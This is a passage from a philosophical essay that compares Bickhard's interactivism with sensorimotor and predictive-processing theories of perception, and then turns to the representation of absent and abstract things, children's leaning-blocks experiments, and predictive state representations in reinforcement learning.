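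Bickhard uses the same fact but emphasizes anticipation. Seeing a line as straight is anticipating that a scan along it *would* leave the pattern unchanged, even if nobody makes the scan. In the notation used earlier, I is the scan and O covers every scan that ends in the pattern it began with. The anticipation is false if the line starts to bend just past the part the person has looked at.

Both accounts have trouble explaining some illusions. Two parallel straight lines drawn across a fan of radiating lines look bowed no matter how often someone scans them. The pattern from each line stays the same during the scan, so by this test both lines should look straight. A defender could say that the changing background interferes with the test, but would need to explain how.

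Color works in a similar way. When someone looks directly at a red patch, its light passes through a yellowish pigment that covers the center of the retina and absorbs up to half of the light at short wavelengths. When she looks to one side, the light misses most of the pigment and lands where color receptors are sparser. For O'Regan and Noë, seeing red is exploring the patch with a practical grasp of the changes that red produces as the eyes move.

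Bickhard adds that these changes form a group, which in mathematics is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Shifting one's gaze 3 degrees right and then 2 degrees left has the same effect as shifting it 1 degree right. Every shift has a reverse, and keeping still counts as a shift of zero. He says that to see a spot as red is to anticipate that any scan around it would yield the "red" group of changes.

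This needs a small correction, because gaze shifts combine in the same way whatever color the spot is. Each shift affects the receptors differently when the spot is red than when it is green. The content of seeing red should therefore come from the effects particular to red, and the group describes only what those effects have in common with the effects of other colors.

O'Regan and Noë draw a prediction from their account. Suppose a computer tracks a woman's eyes and makes a patch red whenever she looks straight at it and green whenever she looks away. With training, red in the center of her vision and green at the edge should come to look like the same color. Nobody had done exactly this experiment when they wrote, but the psychologist Ivo Kohler had asked people to wear glasses that tinted half the visual field blue and the other half yellow. The wearers apparently came to see colors normally,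 though Kohler described their reports only informally.

People can also recognize an animal in a picture that disappears before their eyes have time to move. O'Regan and Noë answer that viewers may be relying on a few familiar features. In one of O'Regan's experiments, people needed hundreds of trials to learn three unfamiliar symbols that vanished as soon as their eyes moved. Even then, they often failed to recognize a symbol shown half a degree away from where they had learned it. Brief glimpses are less of a problem for Bickhard, because his account requires only that the viewer anticipate what a scan would produce.

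### Where the two theories disagree

O'Regan and Noë argue that the world serves as an outside memory, which we can consult by looking when needed, and that the brain contains no "re"-presentation of it. Their evidence includes change blindness. If a flicker covers a picture just as something in it changes, viewers often miss a large change, sometimes while looking straight at it. In a flight simulator, two of eight experienced pilots didn't see an airplane standing on the runway and landed through it.

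These results count against a complete inner picture that people can inspect at will, but they don't rule out a sketchy one, or a detailed one that people fail to compare with what comes next. Nor do they count against Bickhard's view, since he rejects inner pictures too. What he calls representation is close to what O'Regan and Noë call mastery, and they say that the brain codes shape using the laws it has extracted. They quote the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who said that a man looking at a thimble is ready to anticipate how it would look from closer up, though he need not actually anticipate it. Bickhard's conditional indications are this kind of readiness, so the dispute over whether mastery is representation is partly about how to use the word "representation".

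The two theories differ more over truth. O'Regan and Noë give the example of a missile that homes in on an airplane. If the missile turns left, the airplane's image shifts right, and a working guidance system uses this. They add that mastery makes sense only relative to a purpose, since the same missile in a fairground ride would need to follow different rules. But the purpose belongs to the army or the fairground, whereas Bickhard wants the standard of success to belong to the system. He also wants an anticipation that breaks a rule to be false. O'Regan and Noë describe how the brain registers a broken rule but offer no theory of what makes a perceiver's state true or false.

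Interactivism also covers more than perception. For Bickhard, a perceptual interaction is one that an animal engages in mainly to find out what else it could do. By this definition, perceiving includes reading an X-ray, or moving a branch to see what is behind it. But his theory also covers opening a refrigerator and talking to a friend, which aren't ways of perceiving. Sensorimotor theory is narrower, but it addresses in more detail why seeing feels different from hearing. It also has a separate account of awareness. A driver deep in conversation can respond to the car ahead without noticing that it is red, and becomes aware of the color only when she uses it in thinking, planning or talking.

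Brette's *What is computational neuroscience?* gives an example that both sides could accept. For Brette, a listener who knows where a sound comes from expects a certain eye movement to bring the source into the center of her vision. Brette prefers this account to one in which she has an inner record of the sound's angle, because it is hard to say whether that record would be in degrees or radians.

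### Predicting the input

Predictive processing starts from the problem of working out what causes noisy sensory signals. According to the theory, the brain has a generative model, which is a model of how things in the world produce those signals. The model has several levels. Each level predicts the activity of the one below, and the lowest predicts sensory input. The difference between predicted and actual activity, called the prediction error, travels upward and leads the higher levels to revise their predictions.

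Some signals deserve more trust than others, so the brain weights each error by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

ξ = (s − ŝ) / σ²

Here s is the signal, ŝ is the prediction and σ² is the variance the brain expects in the signal. Suppose someone expects a cup to be 40 cm away and the signal from her eyes indicates 46 cm. The weighted error is 6/4 = 1.5 in good light, where the expected variance is 4, but only 6/36 ≈ 0.17 in near darkness, where it is 36.

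Her earlier expectation also has a variance, say 12. The best revised estimate makes the weighted error from her eyes equal the weighted error from that expectation. In good light this happens at 44.5 cm, since (46 − 44.5)/4 = (44.5 − 40)/12. In near darkness it happens at 41.5 cm, so she mostly keeps her original estimate.

The brain can also reduce a prediction error by acting, which proponents call active inference. On this view, a woman reaches for a cup because her brain predicts the signals her arm would send if it were already at the cup. Her arm is still in her lap, so the prediction is wrong, and her muscles remove the error by moving the arm.

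Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed active inference, derives it from a more general claim, the free-energy principle. According to this principle, anything that stays in existence must keep its sensory states within a limited range, and does so by minimizing a quantity called free energy. Free energy is never smaller than the surprise of the input, −ln p(s), where p(s) is the probability of the input under the model. Unlike predictive processing, which is a theory of brains, the free-energy principle is supposed to apply to bacteria as well.

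### Bickhard's objections

Bickhard sees an overlap between predictive processing and interactivism. Both explain why people stop noticing a ticking clock by saying that the brain anticipates the tick and responds only to what it did not anticipate. But in interactivism, each part of the brain anticipates its own activity in the near future. This amounts to predicting input only if the part does nothing but register input.

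One of Bickhard's examples is a rat on an electrified grid that has learned that a tone comes before a shock. If the brain's only aim is to predict its input, the rat could hear the tone, predict the pain correctly, and stay where it is. Similarly, a person could avoid nearly all prediction error by sitting in a dark, silent room. On Bickhard's account, the rat's brain can't get used to pain as it gets used to a ticking clock, so it can anticipate its own activity successfully only by avoiding the shock.

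Friston's reply relies on the technical meaning of surprise. Suppose the rat's model gives comfortable skin a probability of 0.95 and an electric shock a probability of 0.001. The surprise is about 0.05 for comfort and 6.9 for a shock. The tone lets the rat forecast the shock, but its model still gives being shocked a very low probability, so the rat should leave. A person in a dark room would likewise become hungry, which is an improbable state to remain in.

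Bickhard objects that this requires endless exceptions. People eat painfully hot peppers, and they look for dark rooms when they want to sleep. He is too quick to call such exceptions ad hoc, because a probability can depend on the situation, and darkness is quite probable at bedtime. The better objection is that the number 0.001 plays the role of a dislike. If a theorist chooses the probabilities by looking at what the rat avoids, those probabilities don't explain why it avoids shocks. Bickhard leaves something similar unexplained, since he doesn't derive the brain's inability to get used to pain from anything more basic. But he openly says that cost and value are involved, whereas Friston claims to do without them.

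Bickhard also argues that the model's starting point has to be innate, because each level adjusts probabilities over possibilities it already has, and the highest level has no level above it to supply its expectations. He doubts that a system could develop the idea of a chair, the number three or justice from that starting point. Interactivism relies on trial and error instead.

This complaint is fair for models with a fixed list of possibilities, but researchers have also built models that add new categories when the old ones fit badly. Language models, which learn by prediction, can discuss chairs and justice quite well. Whether they represent chairs is a separate question, but prediction has clearly produced more than Bickhard expected. Trial and error also needs a starting repertoire to vary, and appealing to it in general terms doesn't explain how learners find useful variations in a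 reasonable time.

His most basic objection is that prediction error isn't error. The system settles into a state where certain differences are small, much as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl, and the marble makes no mistake on the way down. In interactivism, by contrast, error occurs when an interaction fails.

However, an interactivist failure also begins as a difference between internal states, since the system was ready for O and ended up outside it. If a difference alone can't be an error, this one can't be either. Bickhard relies on self-maintenance to make it more than a difference, and Friston could rely on staying within a range of states in the same way. Bickhard answers that organisms minimize surprise only because ancestors that didn't do so died out, which makes it a fact about their history. That seems to overlook that Friston's principle is supposed to hold for anything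 that persists. If it does, it would apply to Bickhard's chance-made lion as soon as the lion formed.

His stronger reply is that leaving a range of states isn't always bad. A caterpillar leaves its typical range when it turns into a butterfly, and nothing has gone wrong. Animals also play and explore, which exposes them to surprises. Active inference can account for exploration by having agents choose actions partly for the information they expect to gain, accepting some surprise now to reduce it later. The caterpillar is harder to account for, because someone has to decide which range counts, and it is tempting to choose the one that keeps the insect alive.

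### Active inference and Seth's proposal

Bickhard says that predictive processing treats sensory inputs as encodings, and so has the same problems as every other theory that does. This criticism applies to some versions of predictive processing more than others. A system can subtract a predicted signal from an actual one even if neither represents anything, just as a furnace controller can check for a flame signal even if it has no concept of a flame.

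Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2020), in *A tale of two densities*, argue that many writers have misunderstood generative models by confusing active inference with theories centered on the brain. They present active inference as a theory of how the whole organism acts in its surroundings. This reading brings active inference much closer to interactivism, and objections to inner pictures no longer apply to it.

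Active inference leaves open where its generative model comes from. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026), which proposes how a body could generate what active inference describes, points out that active inference presupposes this model, along with preferences and precisions. In the versions closest to Ramstead and colleagues' view, the theorist derives these from the agent's own engagement with the world, which answers the complaint that someone imposed them from outside. But describing how an agent behaves does not yet explain why some of its states are true and others false.

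Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, combined predictive processing with sensorimotor contingencies in 2014. He proposed that the generative model also predicts how input would change under actions that the perceiver doesn't take. For many actions a, the model gives the probability of the next input s′ if the perceiver did a, written p(s′ | s, a). Someone looking at a tomato has predictions about how it would look from the left, from above, and so on. Seth suggests that having so many predictions makes the tomato seem really present. Some people with synesthesia see printed letters as colored, but usually don't think the colors are actually on the page. Seth's explanation is that their brains predict little about how those colors would change with movement.

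Seth's proposal gives predictive processing something very like Bickhard's conditional indications. The perceiver has expectations about interactions that may never happen, and those expectations can be false. The remaining difference is that Seth wants to explain why things seem present, while Bickhard wants to explain why anything is about the world at all. Smells may be a problem for Seth, because a smell can seem fully present even though moving around changes it only vaguely.

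### Reaching for a hologram

A woman sees a cup on a table and reaches for it, but it is a hologram. When she moves her head, the handle comes into view just as a real one would, but when she tries to grasp the cup, she feels nothing there.

| Theory | Before she reaches | When her fingers close on air |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor contingency theory | The visual rules for a cup hold | The rules that link sight with touch fail |
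| Predictive processing | Her model is wrong, but there is little prediction error | Touch produces a large prediction error |
| Interactivism | Her indication that she can grasp a cup is already false | She can discover that it is false |

On the sensorimotor account, nothing goes wrong with her seeing until she reaches, because what she sees changes with her movements as it should. The error is that her hand movements don't produce the sensations that a solid object of that shape would give her. The theory describes this breakdown well, but it doesn't settle whether her earlier experience was false or only incomplete.

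Predictive processing has to distinguish a wrong model from a prediction error. Before she reaches, her model includes a cup that isn't there, but the model predicts her visual input almost perfectly. Suppose that when she closes her hand, her model predicts a pressure of 5 units on her fingertips, with a variance of 0.25, and the actual pressure is 0. The weighted error is (0 − 5)/0.25 = −20, which should be enough to make her conclude that there is no cup. If her fingers were numb with cold and the variance were 25, the weighted error would be only −0.2, and she might try again.

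For an interactivist, her indication that she could grasp a cup was false from the moment she formed it, though her indications about moving her head were true. Her mistake was like the frog's when it faces a fly behind glass, since a good hologram and a real cup put her in the same visual state. Numb fingers would make the mistake harder to detect, but it would still be a mistake.

If somebody tells her about the hologram and she reaches again to wave her hand through it, she expects to feel nothing. According to both predictive processing and interactivism, this reach succeeds. But the hologram still looks like a cup, though she no longer expects to be able to grasp one. Sensorimotor theory explains this most easily, because what she sees still changes with her movements as it would if she were looking at a cup. An interactivist can say that she keeps the visual indications and drops the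 one about grasping. A predictive-processing theorist can say that she keeps the predictions at the levels of her model that deal with vision and revises those at the levels that deal with touch.

The theories have different implications if she wears a glove that presses on her fingers exactly as a cup would. She then gets no prediction error, but her model is still wrong, because it contains a cup and the table is bare. By Bickhard's standard, her indication about grasping is now true, since the grasp ends as indicated. She is wrong only about what would happen if she went further, for example by trying to drink.

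## Objects, absent things and numbers

Frogs, furnace controllers and a woman reaching for a hologram all interact with things nearby. People also think about Julius Caesar, electrons, justice and the number three, which nobody can reach out and touch. A theory based on anticipated interactions might explain how a frog catches flies but not most of human thought. Philosophers call this the scaling-up objection.

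Its best-known version comes from Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*. They were answering researchers who wanted to abandon inner representations altogether and could point to simple robots that worked without them. Clark and Toribio accepted that the robots worked, but noted that the robots always had a signal from their surroundings to steer by. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it requires a creature to deal with something absent or abstract. An absent thing sends no signal that the creature can use. Two examples, from Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, are tomorrow morning's coffee and the number 3. An abstract thing does send signals, but they have no common pattern. Things that belong to the pope, such as his ring and his robes, can look nothing alike.

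Monkeys seem to face such problems too. Macaques that groom a high-ranking female tend to get her support in fights, so fighting them is risky. Other macaques that saw the grooming often avoid the groomers long after it has ended, when nothing in view marks them as dangerous.

Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet explained such behavior without representations. Facchin, who rejects representations, replies that their challenge rests on a false assumption, namely that the information a thinker needs is generally missing from the surroundings. Bickhard's problem is different, because he keeps representations. The doubt is whether representations made of anticipated interactions can be about the right things:

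1. The content of an indication is that a certain interaction would succeed in the system's present situation.
2. Caesar is not in anybody's present situation, and the number three has no location at all.
3. So no indication has content about Caesar or about three.

Interacting with books about Caesar doesn't do much to explain how people represent Caesar, because it seems to provide content about books. Numbers are also a difficulty for Bickhard's view, which identifies content with a class of environments. Arithmetic is the same in every environment, so "7 is prime" and "11 is prime" would both pick out the class of all environments and have the same content.

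Bickhard raised part of this objection to his own view in 1993, when he asked where the abstract environments for interacting with numbers are. He accurately described his answers as only indicative.

### A toy block and a living room

The first resource is what Bickhard calls situation knowledge, the web of linked and conditional indications of what a system could do in its present, extended situation. The earlier example of the refrigerator and the drink inside it described a small part of such a web.

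Some parts of the web hang together in a special way. A child who is looking at the front of a toy block could turn it over and look at the back, then turn it again and look at the front. Let B be the set of interactions that the block makes possible, and M a set of changes such as dropping the block. Bickhard, following Piaget, describes the child's representation of the block by two conditions:

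- From any interaction in B, some chain of interactions leads to any other interaction in B.
- After any change in M, some chain of interactions leads back into B.

M includes chewing the block, leaving it on the floor and going into the next room, and putting it away in the toy box. It does not include crushing or burning the block, because nothing the child does afterwards will bring the interactions back. The child has to discover which changes belong in M.

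The second condition lets the web include things a person can't currently perceive. Bickhard's example for adults is the living room at home, which a traveler assumes is still there even if getting to it would take a plane, a taxi and a train. It stays in her web without her having to check on it, until she learns otherwise, for example that the house has burned down.

These representations can be false, and the child can discover this. If her father has given the block away, she will find that the whole set of indications fails when she opens the toy box.

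On this account, children build such webs piecemeal over roughly their first two years. Experiments that measure how long infants look at a display suggest that they can keep track of an object behind a screen before they can do so for one under a cover or inside a container. Researchers who think that knowledge of objects is innate have found these gaps striking. Interactivists would expect them if infants learn separately, for each kind of hiding, that it leaves the possible interactions with the object intact. A two-year-old who searches for a hidden block acts as though it still exists, but according to Bickhard she doesn't represent its permanence, because she can't interact with permanence as she can with a block.

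The web of indications has trouble representing a particular object rather than one just like it. Suppose the child's sister secretly swaps the block for an exact replica. Every indication still holds, so the web represents only that a block like this one is in the toy box, not that this very block is. This hardly matters for toy blocks, but many children would object to a replica of their teddy bear. An interactivist could try adding indications about where the bear has been, but it isn't obvious how an anticipation can be about the past.

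### A routine that tries three times

Bickhard's account of representing numbers starts with a routine that pushes a stuck door up to three times before passing control to another routine. It needs only a state for the first try that leads to a state for the second, then one for the third, and then an exit, so it doesn't have to represent three. Still, the routine is an instance of three, as a trio of mice is.

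A simple system can interact with doors but not with its own routines, so it can't represent how many times a routine tries a door. Bickhard therefore adds a second system that interacts with the first in much the same way as the first interacts with the world. The second system could tell routines that try three times from those that try twice, and so represent a routine as an instance of three. A third system could interact with the second, and so on. Bickhard calls these layers knowing levels. They have to develop in order, because each higher level interacts with the one below it.

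The number example is incomplete by Bickhard's standards. Telling threes from twos is only contact, so the second system also needs to anticipate something that could fail to happen. It could, for example, indicate that if it paired each try with one of three finger taps, the last try and the last tap would coincide. The indication would be false if the routine tried four times. Similar indications about knocks and mice would bring the representation closer to three in general.

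Even with that addition, the example covers only small whole numbers. Nobody has a routine for trying something a million times, and it is impossible to try something √2 times. Bickhard would presumably say that higher levels represent rules, such as a rule for adding one, and that these rules cover numbers for which a person has no routine. That is plausible, but he gives no such construction for √2, and his account of how a mind moves from one level to the next is in other works.

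Allen, Mirski and Bickhard (2024), in *Beyond the mirror*, illustrate the levels more fully with a child's sense of who she is. At the first level, a girl prefers toy cars to dolls. At the second, she can examine that preference and work out how to get other children to play cars with her. At the third, she can compare the identity she has formed with alternatives, and perhaps change it. They also describe how Aristotle began using letters as abbreviations for the names in his arguments. The letters became variables, which let him study forms of argument apart from their content and eventually build a system of logic. They place that system at the fourth level and know of no evidence for a fifth, though they add that nobody has looked for one directly.

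In their view, only the first step up requires a change in the brain, possibly the maturing of loops that run from the prefrontal cortex through deeper structures and back. Thinking at the second level changes what happens at the first, and a person can then reflect on those changes too. Writing and speech make this much easier, because she can look at a written argument as she would any other object.

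Justice might fit this scheme too. A girl who protests when her brother gets more cake acts as though shares should be equal, without representing that rule. Later she may represent it, and then find that its result seems wrong to her when her brother baked the cake. She can detect this error because she expected the rule to match her reactions and it didn't. But her reactions could be unjust, and then a rule that matched them perfectly would also be wrong, which she couldn't discover by comparing the two.

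### Language as a way of acting

Bickhard denies that anything represents simply by standing for something, so he can't start from the natural explanation that people think about Caesar by using a name that stands for him. His account treats talking as a kind of interaction.

When two people meet, what each can do depends on how the other understands the situation, including what the other thinks they are doing. If their understandings fit together, as when both think they are playing chess, they have what Bickhard calls a situation convention. An utterance changes that shared understanding. Saying "checkmate" ends the game, and a chairwoman who calls a meeting to order turns a room of people chatting into a meeting.

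The result depends on the situation as well as on the words, as the value of a mathematical function depends on its argument:

new situation = u(old situation)

Here u is the utterance. "He crossed it with an army" has one result in a conversation about Caesar and the Rubicon and another in a conversation about Hannibal and the Alps.

According to Bickhard, the simpler view that words act directly on the listener's mind is only partly right. A soldier can understand an order without obeying it. The order still changes what the soldier and the officer can do next, because the soldier can now obey or disobey it.

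A toddler can use language in this way before she understands that words stand for things. When she shouts "no!", she changes the situation and her parents understand the change. According to *Beyond the mirror*, she can also chat about clouds and pets, but can't yet consider the hidden causes of what they do. The paper uses this to explain two findings about three-year-olds. Unlike older children, they tend to believe an adult who tells them a toy is in one place, even if they saw someone put it in another. Yet they are often too skeptical about historical figures and fantasy characters. On this interpretation, the adult's words directly change the toy's location in the child's web, because she can't yet assess the words separately from their effect. Her web contains hardly anything about a historical figure for words to change.

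This explanation fits both findings, but it was proposed after they were known, and there are simpler ones. For example, adults are usually right about where toys are, and a three-year-old has few ways of checking claims about history.

A speaker's expectations about a conversation can also be wrong. Someone who mentions Caesar and expects to hear about Rome may get a reply about something else. But a conversation can go exactly as anticipated even when what people say in it is false. Two people who both wrongly think that Caesar was an emperor could talk about him for an hour without either being surprised. So fluent talk about Caesar, which language models can also produce, does not show that the speaker's beliefs about him are true.

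### Two blocks that lean on each other

If Bickhard is right about knowing levels, children should go through a period, before the second level develops, when they can handle objects competently but can't think about relations between them. He proposed a test for this in 1978. Allen and Bickhard ran it in *Stage fright* (2018) with 74 American children aged three to five, three of whom declined to take part.

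An experimenter held a toy block on its edge and asked a child whether it would fall or stay up when she let go. It fell. She did the same with a second block, which also fell. Then she leaned the two blocks against each other and asked the question again. The right answer was that they would stay up, because each supported the other. Each child was tested with small blocks, large blocks and pieces of cardboard, and passed by getting at least two of the three right.

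In a harder version, the experimenter held two blocks side by side so that only one leaned on a third block, and the child had to predict what each would do. The experimenter then repeated this with the two blocks glued together. The children also took three tests of whether they understood that people can have false beliefs. In one, a child finds a toy horse in a crayon box and has to say what a friend who hasn't looked inside will think is there.

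| Age | Passed leaning blocks | Passed harder version | Passed false-belief tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 of 27 (44%) | 1 of 22 (5%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| 4 | 17 of 20 (85%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| 5 | 20 of 23 (87%) | 16 of 23 (70%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |

On the simple version, performance jumps between ages three and four and barely changes afterward. Surprisingly many three-year-olds got it wrong, which few other theories of how children understand objects would have predicted. Bickhard's theory predicts a jump but not the age at which it happens, so the age of four comes from the data.

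*Beyond the mirror* summarizes the result by saying that three-year-olds fail, which is too strong when 44 percent of them passed. Guessing could account for that figure, since a child who guesses has an even chance of getting at least two out of three. But guessing would leave only about 3 of the 27 with no right answers, and 10 had none. Many of the children who failed were probably saying "fall" consistently. (Some of the zeros may have another cause, because Allen and Bickhard scored an answer as wrong if the child had misjudged either single block.)

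In *Age 4 transitions*, Allen, Çelik and Bickhard (2021) repeated the simple version with 72 children in Istanbul. They scored all nine answers, including the six about single blocks. The average score was 6.2 at age three, 8.1 at four and 8.5 at five. Scores stopped rising steeply at about 47 months (95 percent confidence interval 42 to 52 months). The children saw the outcome after every question, but more than two thirds of those who got the leaning blocks wrong at first kept getting them wrong.

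Alternatively, the children may get stuck on an answer, saying "fall" again because they have just seen two blocks fall. Younger children do something similar. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, gave 153 two-year-olds search tasks, including one in which a newly inserted hidden shelf blocked a falling ball. The children first searched where they had seen the ball during familiarization.

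To test this explanation, Allen and colleagues had the children play a game of saying "day" to a picture of the moon and "night" to a picture of the sun. They also tested the children's memory for the order of balloons in a tube and their ability to switch between sorting cards by color and by shape. Scores in the day-night game correlated with leaning-blocks scores at 0.39, but this fell to 0.16 after controlling for age, which was not statistically significant. The correlation for card sorting fell from 0.49 to 0.17. Memory was not significantly related to leaning-blocks scores even before controlling for age. Allen and colleagues concluded that none of these abilities explains the results.

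However, Allen and Bickhard applied the opposite standard to false belief in the earlier study. The correlation between the simple blocks task and the false-belief tests fell from 0.41 to 0.16 after controlling for age, and they took the overall pattern as support for a single development behind both. They reasoned that controlling for age removes the effect of that shared development. But then it should also remove the effect of whatever blocks and card sorting share. Shoe size would probably correlate with both tasks too, and that correlation would shrink after controlling for age.

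A new task provides better evidence. Children watched an experimenter put three colored "candies" into a transparent tube, and had to say in what order a toy monster would eat them after she turned the tube around. About 40 percent of three-year-olds passed, compared with about 90 percent of older children. The correlation with leaning blocks was 0.25 after controlling for age, and 0.29 after also controlling for the other three abilities. These correlations are modest, but they suggest that something besides age links performance on the two tasks. Another new task asked about the shape an elastic band takes when someone removes pegs from inside it. Performance didn't jump at age four, and it wasn't related to leaning blocks after controlling for age. Allen and colleagues decided that this task probably doesn't measure reflection.

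Two other groups also attribute the changes around age four to a single development. The psychologist Josef Perner and his colleagues think that children come to understand that representations, such as signs and beliefs, can misrepresent. Philip Zelazo's group thinks that children become able to combine conflicting rules under a higher rule. Allen and Bickhard reply that the leaning blocks involve no signs or beliefs, and no conflicting descriptions of the same block. This seems right as a reply to Perner but is weaker against Zelazo, because "single blocks fall" and "propped blocks stay up" do conflict, as the 2021 paper more or less concedes.

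The children may also just need more practice. A toddler who has propped a book against a wall could learn that propped things stay up, and this would be an ordinary first-level indication. Bickhard accepts that a child could learn to pass any particular test this way, so the test has to be new to the child. Neither study measured how much propping the children had done. Asking about the leaning pair before any single block has fallen would also be an easy way to test whether the children are stuck on an answer.

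The claim about levels is hard to refute in its present form, because a three-year-old who passes a test may have had practice, and a five-year-old who fails may be capable of reflection but not yet have learned to apply it to the problem. Allen, Mirski and Bickhard give the second explanation for Japanese children, who pass one standard false-belief test at six or later, compared with about four in Western countries. They suggest, plausibly, that Japanese culture directs children's attention more to relations between people than to individual minds.

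### A star, a general, a formula and a planet

Distance alone is not a problem for the theory, since using a telescope should count as perception just as reading an X-ray does. An astronomer who thinks a star is about 33 light-years away can anticipate that its apparent position will shift by 0.2 arcseconds between January and July, as the earth moves to the other side of the sun. If it shifts by only 0.02, the star is ten times as far away as she thought. Physicists can be wrong about electrons in much the same way, by anticipating readings their instruments don't give.

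But suppose the astronomer believes that a star 1,000 light-years away still exists, when in fact it exploded 400 years ago. Her belief is false, yet every observation she makes in her lifetime will turn out as she anticipates, because the light from the explosion won't arrive for another 600 years. An interactivist could say that her belief includes an indication of what she would find if she were at the star now. That would correctly make the belief false, but she has no way of getting there. Bickhard's web reaches the living room through a plane, a taxi and a train, and he doesn't explain how it reaches places to which no chain of interactions leads.

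Beliefs about Caesar are harder for interactivism to explain. A historian who believes that he crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC anticipates what she would find in letters and inscriptions, and a reliable letter that placed him elsewhere that year could prove her wrong. But other beliefs about him have no such consequences. Either Caesar ate an even number of olives on his fortieth birthday or he didn't, and surely nothing anyone could do now would turn out differently in the two cases. If truth depends on how the believer's own interactions would go, nothing makes the belief that the number was even true or false.

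Bickhard could accept that such beliefs have no truth value, which is hard to believe. Or he could allow anticipations about what somebody at the table would have seen. The olives would then have a definite number again, but the anticipation would no longer be about anything the historian herself can do, and she could never discover her error. *Beyond the mirror* implies that representing historical people takes reflection. That might explain why three-year-olds have difficulty with Caesar, but it doesn't explain how an adult's thought is about him and not about another general with a similar career, which is the same problem as with the child and the swapped block.

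Interactivism does better with false mathematical beliefs, at least initially. In the seventeenth century the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form

2^(2ⁿ) + 1

is prime. For n from 0 to 4 the formula gives 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, which are all prime. For n = 5 it gives 4,294,967,297. In 1732 Leonhard Euler showed that this equals 641 × 6,700,417. Fermat's belief included the indication that dividing the number by 641 would leave a remainder. That was false before anyone tried it, like the frog's indication about the fly behind glass.

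The example also suggests an answer to the worry that "7 is prime" and "11 is prime" have the same content. The two beliefs involve different calculations, so they differ in what the person is prepared to do, even though both are true in every environment. To give this answer, Bickhard would have to say that content depends on the interaction as well as on the class of environments where it succeeds.

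A more serious difficulty is that the second level checks its arithmetic by interacting with the first. Suppose a man always makes the same mistake in mental arithmetic, so that he gets a remainder of 1 whenever he divides 91 by 7. He anticipates a remainder and finds one, so if a belief is true when the interaction goes as anticipated, his belief that 91 isn't divisible by 7 is true. He could find the mistake by dealing 91 coins into 7 equal piles, or by asking someone else. But dealing coins is impractical for very large numbers, and other people could make the same mistake. To call the belief false in that case, Bickhard needs a standard for calculating *correctly*, and an account of how people actually calculate doesn't supply one.

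Bickhard can explain thoughts about things that don't exist more easily than his opponents can. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and astronomers later called it Vulcan. If a thought represents whatever causes it or corresponds to it, it is hard to see how a thought about Vulcan could represent anything, since Vulcan never existed. For an interactivist, the thought consists of indications, such as that pointing a telescope at a certain place near the sun would lead to seeing a small disk. Astronomers searched for decades without finding the planet, so the indications were false.

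Fiction is different, because nobody expects to find Sherlock Holmes by going to Baker Street. Someone who says that Holmes lived in Oxford Street will still be contradicted, but by other readers and by the books. On this account, the difference between Holmes and Caesar lies in the rest of the web of indications. A person who knows that Holmes is fictional has no indications about finding his grave or his tax records, whereas a historian has many such indications about Caesar. A child who has only heard stories about the two men would have the same sort of web for both, and it seems right that she might not know which was real.

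## Learned world models in reinforcement learning

A program that plays video games never has to think about Caesar. It has to work out what will happen if it presses a button, which is the sort of problem that interactivism handles best. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a world model and uses its predictions to choose what to do. (Model-free programs learn which actions tend to pay off, without a separate component for predicting their results.)

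### A state made of predictions

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposes the closest formal match to Bickhard's theory. Conventional models list the hidden states an environment could be in and estimate the current one. The paper proposes that a program instead keep in memory predictions of what it would observe if it acted in certain ways.

Their basic unit is a test, a sequence of actions and observations such as "push, and the door moves". The prediction for a test is the probability that its observations would occur, in order, if the system took its actions. After a history h of actions and observations, the state is a list of q predictions:

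p(h) = [P(t₁ | h), P(t₂ | h), ..., P(t_q | h)]

The list must contain enough information to work out the probability of every other test. When the system takes action a and observes o, it updates each prediction:

P(tᵢ | h, a, o) = P(o, then tᵢ | h, a) / P(o | h, a)

Suppose a caretaker locks a door on 30 percent of days and then leaves it alone for the rest of the day. In the morning, the system gives a probability of 0.7 that a push would move the door, and the same probability that two pushes in a row would both move it. If the system pushes and the door moves, its prediction for another push becomes 0.7/0.7 = 1. If the door sticks, the prediction becomes 0/0.3 = 0, because a door that sticks once will stick again that day.

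In a less obvious example from Littman and colleagues, a system is in one of five positions in a row. "Float" moves it one step left or right at random (at either end, it may stay put), and "reset" moves it to the right-hand end. It observes 1 if it resets when it is already at that end, and 0 otherwise. The probability that a reset would give 1 is 1 just after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and so on down toward 0.2. A record of the last ten observations can't track this probability, because it can't distinguish 11 floats from 20. Two predictions can track it without referring to positions: the probability that a reset would give 1, and the probability that a float followed by a reset would. Just after a reset, the pair is (1, 0.5), and successive floats change it to (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.375) and (0.375, 0.375).

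These predictions closely resemble Bickhard's conditional indications, with probabilities added. Each concerns an interaction, and each holds whether or not the system acts on it. However, Littman and colleagues considered only how to predict the environment, not how to control it, so the system doesn't choose actions based on their predicted results.

The update formula also makes no allowance for the system's predictions being wrong. Its denominator is the probability the system had given to what it then observed, so a small denominator means a surprise, and the formula treats every surprise as information about the environment. If a faulty sensor gives 0 when the system resets twice in a row, a reading that should be impossible, the formula divides 0 by 0 and produces no next state.

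### Knowledge that a program can check

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote several short notes around 2000 about how a program could check what it knows. Sutton (2000) proposed that much of our knowledge consists of predictions about what will happen if you start in a certain situation and behave a certain way until some event occurs. For example, if you go to the corner, a bus will come within an hour. A person or a program can check such a prediction by behaving that way until the event occurs.

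In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) proposed the verification principle, that a program can build and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. He argued that if people have to find the errors, the program's knowledge can't grow beyond what people can keep track of.

In a note from the day before, Sutton (2001) complained that most robots of the time could not do this. A robot might use its camera to recognize doorways and steer by them. But if it failed to get through something it had taken for a doorway, it would not use the failure to get better at recognizing doorways unless a person stepped in. Sutton also argued that a chair detector relies on people to say which things are chairs, but a robot that can try to sit and measure how well it succeeded can correct its own detector.

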